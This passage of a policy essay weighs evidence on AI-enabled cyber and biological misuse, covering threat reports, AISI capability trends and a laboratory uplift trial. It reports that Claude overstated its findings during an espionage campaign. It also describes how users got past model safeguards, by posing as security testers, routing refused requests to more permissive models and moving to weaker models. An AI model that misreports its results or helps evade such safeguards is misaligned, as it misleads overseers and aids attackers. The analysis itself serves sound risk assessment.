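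These figures count discovered flaws, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Ten thousand discoveries could easily overwhelm the people who maintain the software. It is also unclear how much of the head start came from Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. Skilled attackers could presumably find some of them too, so withholding the model may have protected the public less than the total suggests.

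OpenAI also gives defenders special access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, organisations must register to use the OpenAI and Anthropic models that are best at exploiting security flaws. In June 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse security work. Axios reports that it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on important benchmarks. OpenAI also runs Daybreak, a programme similar to Glasswing, and said in September that it would use Daybreak to widen access to GPT-6 Astra and loosen that model's cyber safeguards. Benchmark scores are weaker evidence than Glasswing's count, because they show only what defenders could do with these models, while the count records something defenders did.

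Both companies have to decide whom to trust. A small group is easier to vet, but it will probably leave out many volunteers who maintain free software and many hospitals with one overworked technician. Including more people can protect more systems, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

Z.ai gave defenders much less time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. In the hypothetical case above, the first fix would still have been two weeks away when the weights came out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so the delay protected the public more than the safeguards could afterwards.

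They acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach in 2026. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes publishing the weights of dangerous models, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's point holds for a company with skilled engineers, but most hospitals are more like the one Papadatos describes.

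### If progress is too fast

Toner isn't certain that her strategy will work. She is pessimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, during major economic and political upheaval. She also worries that someone could invent a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

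A steady buffer doesn't help much if new threats arrive faster than defenders can deal with them. Suppose one group of experts needs nine months to prepare for each new dangerous capability. If a new one appears every 12 months, the group can keep up, though with a five-month buffer each defence will be four months late. If a new one appears every four months, nine will have appeared after three years and the group will have dealt with only four. Hiring more experts would help only if enough trained people exist.

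Toner described open-weight equivalents as arriving "months or years" after a frontier model, and the lags measured in 2026 were months. In cybersecurity, at least, her pessimistic case now looks fairly plausible.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments focus on better cybersecurity instead. This is right about the long run but undervalues temporary delays. If a three-month delay can protect two thirds of the machines that would otherwise be exposed, governments have good reason to seek it.

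Some defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts, so governments can't wait until a frontier model shows the capability. They would have to start building vaccine factories and developing broad-spectrum antivirals before any model could help someone start an epidemic. In such cases, preparing society requires the same kind of long-range forecast as building safeguards for future models, but the risk of waste is lower because the factories would also be useful in a natural pandemic.

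## Whether records of misuse give warning in time

Matching safeguards to the observed threat works only if the record of misuse reveals a danger while there is still time to act. Most of the public record comes from AI companies' reports on some of the accounts they have banned. These reports have given a few months' notice of important changes in cybercrime. They contain much less about attacks that could kill thousands of people, because nobody has documented such an attack that relied on AI.

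### What the threat reports describe

Microsoft and OpenAI published their first joint findings in February 2024. They had caught hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using language models for research, translation and help with code. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely.

Much of the misuse OpenAI saw in 2025 still relied on old methods. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes accounts that had apparently used its models to help people get IT jobs by deception. By October, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since it began reporting. It concluded that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

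Anthropic and Google were starting to find more worrying cases. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware. In November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains within the past year and were using malware that could change its behaviour while running. The change wasn't clear-cut, though. In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was still describing productivity gains, in tasks such as researching targets and writing malware.

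In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day attack it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day attack uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals had planned to use this one on a large scale, but Google found it and alerted the maker, perhaps before anyone used it. The attack code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which are typical of a language model. These are decent circumstantial evidence that AI was involved, but they can't show how much of the work it did. Google also noted that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

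Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers were a varied group:

- Russian spies went after more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Their AI agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it.
- A Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and had AI agents search for new software flaws around the clock.
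- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, attacked European political parties and media through AI accounts that belonged to other people.

Fraud and propaganda are also common in these reports. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) says OpenAI banned romance scammers and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and also lists a smear campaign against Japan's first female prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and used ChatGPT to automate their work. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese company that ran dating apps where more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

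In most of these cases, AI added speed and scale. People still chose the targets of the cyberattacks and looked through what they had stolen. But Anthropic had no control group of similar criminals working without AI, so it estimated the uplift rather than measuring it.

Anthropic had also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they get AI to coordinate an attack, rather than by their technical skill. Neither this analysis nor the September report shows how common misuse is, because the analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and the report covers cases it chose because they were unusual.

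### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's best-known misuse case is an espionage campaign that it made public in November 2025 under the codename GTG-1002. Anthropic believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded at a few of them. The group disguised the work as legitimate security testing. According to AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications, Anthropic found that Claude carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

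Many security researchers were sceptical, and AI CERTs notes that the claims had little independent validation. An analyst at the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that defenders normally use to check a report and look for the same intruders. The 90% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because an attack can consist of hundreds of routine steps and a few hard ones. Anthropic admitted that Claude had often overstated its findings and claimed to have login details that didn't work.

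These are good reasons to doubt how much the AI contributed, but weaker reasons to doubt that such attacks were coming. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of operating in every class of attacker it investigated. This time it published technical traces for several groups, and one method it attributed to the Russian spies matched one Microsoft had described in July. Google's researchers separately found attackers using some of the same freely available AI attack tools.

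### How much notice the reports gave

In a threat report published on 8 September 2026, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, though it thought they might be heading that way (Help Net Security, *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Google announced that AI-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google威脅情報報告*, from the Hong Kong news outlet am730, describes the first case Google had observed of AI turning a security fix into a working attack with no human involved. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* adds that Google linked the tool to activity against French websites.

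The September report was therefore right about the direction, and gave about ten weeks' notice. That is enough time for Anthropic to strengthen a classifier, but not for thousands of hospitals to learn to install security fixes faster. Anyone who took "not yet" as a reason to relax would have lost most of that time.

The GTG-1002 report gave somewhat more notice. Anthropic described a state-sponsored group's methods in November 2025, and by the spring of 2026 a lone activist was running AI agents in much the same way. A developer that started work on a safeguard after reading the report had at most about half a year.

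Google sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to make its findings sound dramatic. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes one of those products, declares that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat researchers, is more restrained in the Hindustan Times, where he says attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

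Records are much harder to interpret in biology. Anthropic's September report includes five biological cases, which it believes are the first that any private company has published. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim they intended harm. Two of them were studying changes to viruses that could lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous disease. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its controls, but not that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

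A government that waits for clear evidence of biological misuse may wait too long, because a skilled attacker would try to look like an ordinary scientist. The people who state a harmful purpose openly are likely to be the least competent. Some participants in a weapons programme may not even know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

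### What three quiet years can prove

The absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the danger is small if such disasters would be rare even when the danger is large.

Suppose three years pass without a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. If attacks happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

e^(−λT)

A 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a quiet spell would happen only 5% of the time. For three years:

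e^(−3λ) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ 3 ≈ 3 ÷ 3 = 1 attack a year

Three years without an attack are too few to rule out a rate of one attack a year, though they don't show that such a rate is likely. By the same standard, it would take 30 years without an attack to rule out a rate of one a decade.

Three years without an attack are also weak evidence that the risk is small rather than moderate. If attacks happen once every ten years on average, the chance of three years without one is 74%. If they happen once every hundred years, the chance is 97%. Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely should end up only 57% confident in the lower one, although the higher rate implies ten times the expected harm.

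The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful while models are improving. If the rate starts at r and doubles every year, the expected number of attacks in three years is r + 2r + 4r, or 7r. The upper bound on r is then 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.4 attacks in the first year. This allows up to 1.7 attacks in the third year and 3.4 in the fourth, so a record without attacks rules out even less about the year ahead. Better safeguards could also lower the rate.

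There are other reasons to think the rate is low. Few groups have ever tried to cause mass casualties with a disease, and the laboratory work is difficult. Those are better grounds for considering the danger small than a run of years without a recorded attack. The record is much more useful for common kinds of misuse. A company that catches 200 phishing operations a month will soon notice if the number doubles.

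### Safeguards that hide the danger

A safeguard that works also removes some of the evidence that it is needed. One of the scientists in Anthropic's report spent weeks planning bird flu research with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on its stronger models, so the scientist used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. This result shows only how much a weak model adds to dangerous biology, but someone who saw nothing else could conclude that AI in general adds little.

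The same problem affects the cyber cases. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, but both have extra safeguards, and the public can't use Mythos at all. The lack of detected hacking could mean that the safeguards work or that few attackers have tried these models. It is no reason to think that either model would be safe without these protections.

A developer can partly solve this by studying the requests it blocks. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service.

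Blocked requests can disappear from the record too. The developer later changed the platform to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, and added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. If Anthropic had counted only blocked requests, it might have concluded that interest in dangerous research was fading. Anthropic could see the change partly because the developer had used Claude to write much of the code.

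### What one company can see

Each company mainly sees what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers rarely use only one platform and sometimes use several AI models. OpenAI had already seen this in 2025, when Russian propagandists apparently used ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models, so no single company could have seen the whole operation.

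Some cases are discovered only because someone other than the model's developer notices them. Google doesn't think the criminals behind the zero-day attack used its Gemini model, so it learned of the attack from the code rather than from its records of Gemini's users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. Developers may also lack records of how their own models are used. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through a service that doesn't keep the content of requests, and nobody keeps central records of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

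In the same week of September 2026, Google reported that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets, and Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal whose AI agents looked for weaknesses in live websites and exploited them without supervision. The companies may define "fully autonomous" differently, since a person still chose the targets in Anthropic's case. Even so, someone who read only Google's report would have thought the threat less advanced than someone who read both would have.

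The companies describe this blind spot themselves. They already share some findings with one another and with governments. A government could also require all large developers to report serious misuse to one body, which could combine their partial records.

### Near misses and the Challenger launch

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how an organisation can get used to danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through a joint.

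Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, beginning in 1981. Each time, the shuttle had come home safely, and NASA and the booster manufacturer had judged the damage an acceptable risk. When they later found worse damage, they compared it with damage they had already accepted, so it seemed only slightly unusual. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, so an organisation can make this mistake without being reckless.

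AI developers have near misses too. Anthropic discovered that a group in northern Yemen had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts. By then the group also had simulation software that didn't depend on Claude. If developers saw many cases like this and none led to a known death, they might come to treat them as routine.

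There is little public evidence that AI companies have become used to the danger. Anthropic introduced new classifiers for explosives and weapons after its investigations into weapons development. It also tightened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 without waiting for an AI-assisted attack. However, a company has more reason to publicise its improvements than to disclose a warning it ignored.

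The closest parallel is probably Anthropic's 2024 decision to test its models less often after it finished one round of tests slightly late. This resembles the pattern Vaughan described, in which a harmless departure from a rule becomes the new rule, although Anthropic disclosed the change and had a decent reason for it.

The claim that AI developers have become complacent about misuse is therefore conjecture. Vaughan could trace NASA's reasoning because investigators had obtained its internal documents after the disaster. Outsiders have no comparable documents from AI companies, so the lack of evidence of complacency shouldn't be very reassuring.

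### When the fears were too large

Supporters of matching safeguards to observed threats can reply that records of misuse have corrected exaggerated fears, such as the early ones about GPT-2, at least as often as they have hidden real dangers. In May 2026, Google still hadn't found that its AI gave propagandists any breakthrough ability, though they used it for routine work. Hultquist's observation that attackers mostly exploit known flaws also suggests that a company can still protect itself quite well by fixing those flaws faster, rather than preparing only for exotic new attacks.

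False alarms can also make people less careful. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the past warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This is probably because people who have sheltered for nothing several times are slower to shelter again.

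A developer that repeatedly announces it cannot rule out a catastrophe could have the same effect on governments. But false tornado warnings are easier to identify, because the tornado either comes or doesn't. A warning about AI that seems false may just be early, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was.

Warnings are also harder to trust when outsiders can't check them. The National (2026) quotes a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic's September report was another set of unverifiable claims that the media repeated without question. One post is weak evidence of public opinion, but the complaint has some merit, especially for the biology cases, where Anthropic did not name the countries, institutions or pathogens.

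David Stiefel, who works on biological policy, takes a more favourable view in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He welcomes the report as real evidence in a debate that had relied too much on hypotheticals, and argues against dismissing it or overreacting to it. This is sensible, but he takes too much comfort from Anthropic having detected and disrupted every case in it. A company can't report the cases it failed to detect, and the people behind the chikungunya platform were back within days of losing their accounts.

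### Predictions that an attack could test

A warning is easier to judge if its author states in advance what would prove it wrong. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) try to do this for cyber, biological and chemical terrorism in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and ask what went wrong. The paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how that attack may happen.

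Suppose someone predicts that the first attackers will use an open-weight model. The prediction would be supported if the first attack used such a model and refuted if it used a hosted one. More years without an attack would do neither, because the prediction is about how an attack will happen, not how soon.

One correct prediction would prove little, since it could be luck. Nine would be stronger evidence, because if they were independent and each had an even chance of being right by luck, the chance of getting all nine right would be 1 in 512. But predictions about a single attack are unlikely to be independent. For example, attackers who use an open-weight model are less likely to leave records with an AI company, so someone who correctly predicts the type of model will probably also be right about the records.

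The drawback is that a full test requires an attack. Failed and foiled plots could provide partial tests earlier, if investigators published which models the plotters used, what help they got and which safeguards stopped them. AI companies can supply some of this information from their records, but police and intelligence agencies would have to supply the rest.

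## Whether capability gains can be forecast well enough to plan on

Records of misuse have provided a few months' notice at best, so a developer that needs longer has to forecast, and it can at least extrapolate from measured capabilities. In cybersecurity, these have grown quickly and fairly regularly, though even the people who design the tests have underestimated the growth. Test scores in biology have also risen quickly, but it is much less clear how much the models help people in a laboratory.

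### How fast cyber ability doubles

AISI tests models on self-contained exercises that involve finding and exploiting a weakness in a target system. An exercise's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It uses a model's results to calculate a time horizon, the length of exercise at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

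AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. It estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months.

The two estimates cover different periods, so the drop between them doesn't show that progress suddenly accelerated over one winter. The 8-month estimate, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls an upper bound, includes models from as far back as early 2023. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason step by step. Progress may have sped up then, and including older models in the first estimate may have hidden the change for a year.

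The newer figure is reasonably solid for what it covers. Leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests on software tasks. But the next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

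AISI couldn't tell, partly because it had run out of hard exercises. Only six of its exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI uses the cap so that it can compare models over the years, and accepts that the cap understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

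AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law. The exercises also cover only some of the skills a real attack requires.

### The test that was supposed to last

AISI's next update came from a harder test, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that a model has to attack from beginning to end. AISI spent five months building this one, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has modern security controls and, unlike with AISI's earlier ranges, its designers didn't plant a way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

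In December 2026, AISI announced that two AI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated research network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 runs, and Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

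The result has several caveats. AISI ran the models with their safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security fixes. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without the hacking that should have been required.

AISI's prediction was about a network without the router mistake, which excuses it slightly. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and made no progress. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the network's design, told organisations not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might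 be more secure than many real ones.

Few forecasters could have been better placed than AISI, which had designed the test and often gets to try new models before release. If AISI misjudged what models could do within the year, a company or ministry planning for 2029 shouldn't expect to do better.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as finding "no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down. It is sensible to assume by default that the acceleration will continue, but a lack of evidence for a slowdown is weaker support for that assumption than direct evidence would be.

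### Why a steady index can hide a jump

General measures of AI progress have risen much more steadily. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score rose from about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly above that trend, yet it was one of the two models that went from never to always on Zero Energy.

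Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been much too low.

An index of AI capabilities can stay smooth when one ability jumps, because it averages over many abilities. Suppose an index is the plain average of 40 tests, each scored out of 100, and one test measures breaking into networks. If that score leaps from 0 to 100 while the others grow as usual, the index gains an extra 2.5 points, which would look like somewhat faster general progress.

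The leap itself needn't come from any sudden change inside the model. A long attack has many steps, and a failure at any one of them can end it. If an attack has 32 steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, then:

chance of completing the attack = p^32

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes about 3% of attacks. At 95% it completes 19%, and at 98% it completes 52%. Going from 90% to 98% makes the whole attack about fifteen times as likely to work, though it looks like modest progress on a test of single steps.

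AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated small corporate network with no defenders, where the attacker already has a foothold. In December 2025 AISI still reported that models struggled with multi-stage attacks. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, those results imply success rates of about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. A gap of two percentage points per step therefore doubles the overall rate, though ten attempts each are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was the better attacker.

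The formula assumes that every step is equally hard and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Both assumptions are probably false. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 98% of the time. If its failures all fall in the same few runs, it completes 98% of attacks. If no run contains more than one failure, 64% of runs contain a failure and it completes only 36%. The formula's 52% lies between these extremes. Real models can also retry failed steps, which is probably one reason AISI gets better results when it allows more tokens.

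So the calculation explains how a jump can happen, but it is a poor way to predict one. Even if the independence assumption held, a forecaster might expect 98% success per step when the true rate was one percentage point higher or lower, which would make the overall rate 72% or 38%. Success on one network also doesn't reliably carry over to another. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones in AISI's tests but never solved Zero Energy.

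### Test scores in biology

Judged by tests alone, AI models have improved about as dramatically in biology as in cybersecurity. AISI asks models and experts with doctorates the same open-ended questions about experiments. The experts score about 40% on the biology questions. Models first overtook them in 2024, and by late 2025 the best model's score was up to 60% higher than theirs. On questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts.

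AISI also had people without a scientific background write instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. In *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests from June 2026, models carry out tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed experts. *ABC-Bench* (2026) also reports a laboratory test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a program that got a robot to assemble DNA.

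Cyberattacks happen on computers, so a simulated network is at least a suitable place to test one. Biological work also needs someone who can keep cells alive and notice when a culture looks wrong.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps novices with the tasks involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on harmless versions of the tasks. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials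 to use.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference well within what chance could produce. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

So few people finished that Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results from all the tasks for a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

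These figures are much less alarming than the results of the uplift study in Bengio and colleagues' review, which found that AI helped substantially on stand-in tasks. But they don't show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

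Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between test scores and results. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices had no way of knowing. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. Heavier AI users did no better at growing cells than lighter users.

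Participants in the trial relied mostly on models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 becoming available partway through. By December 2026 the newest of these was well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do. The participants were also novices. A trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes, and might therefore gain more from its good advice.

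Newer laboratory evidence is scarce. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on this trial for evidence on laboratory work. It also describes a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. AI seems to help novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer, and much less with laboratory work. That gap could narrow if robots take over more of the manual work, although few would-be terrorists have laboratory robots.

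### What forecasters got wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore judged that these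 measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over 0.3%. Nobody has measured that effect, so for planning purposes the estimate is informed opinion.

Most of the experts and superforecasters also predicted that AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

Experts have also overestimated AI, although the evidence above, taken alone, suggests that they underestimate it and that the 1.5% scenario had already arrived. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' trial before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

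The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their medians were 40% with AI and 30% without it, while the superforecasters' were 16% and 8%. Perhaps people who do this work every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. The sample included only 17 virologists, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

Forecasters therefore expected AI to pass the test much later than it did and to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. A planner who corrected only the first mistake would expect large numbers of capable amateurs too soon, while correcting only the second would lead the planner to expect them too late. The trial also casts doubt on the 1.5% estimate, because the experts had tied it to a test score that turned out to mean less for novices than they thought.

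When Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the trial's result, the median estimated probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the result and one another's answers, but that doesn't mean their estimates became more accurate.

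The forecasters also predicted that if the trial were repeated with newer models, a median of 7% of the AI group would finish in 2026 and 11% in 2030. That is a very gradual rise given that o3 had just surprised their field, and Parry and colleagues wonder whether these forecasts will again prove too low. The forecasters said that if a repeat found that 25% finished with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%.

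### How far ahead a plan can reach

For cyberattacks, a developer or government can sensibly plan on the measured trend for about six months, and use it as a rough guide for a year. Beyond that, too much depends on which doubling time is right. This is how many times longer the tasks that models can complete would become at AISI's two estimated rates:

| Months ahead | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
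|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 8 | 34 |

The higher figure is 1.4 times the lower one at six months, which a safety margin can cover, but more than four times as large at two years.

The error matters most to a developer deciding when to start building a safeguard. Suppose its models will be dangerous when they can complete tasks ten times as long as they can now, and the safeguard takes a year to build. At the slower rate, the danger is about 27 months away and the developer can wait 15 months. At the faster rate, the danger is under 16 months away and the developer can wait less than four months. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 turn out to be part of a trend in which task length doubles every three months, the danger is ten months away and the developer should have started two months ago.

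Since AISI's successive estimates and its prediction about Zero Energy all proved too slow, a cyber planner should use the fastest rate the evidence supports and check it against every new model. Even then, the planner won't know when a particular attack will start to work.

Biology has no comparable trend to plan on. Test scores show a trend, but the trial showed that they can be badly misleading about what novices can do. The trial itself measured work in a real laboratory, but only once and with one generation of models, so its result can't establish a trend.

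Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wants researchers to run such trials about every six months. In a post for METR (2026), he notes that developers released four new frontier models during this one. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though he thinks later ones could be quicker. They would also have to be larger. By a standard calculation, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 5% to 10%, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

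Under Righetti's schedule, months would pass between trials, and a model released in that time might be more dangerous than anyone had measured. He advises companies to have stronger safeguards ready before a trial shows the need for them. He accepts the gap for hosted models if misuse is unlikely, but not for releases that a developer can't reverse.

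## How a chosen level of defence is justified

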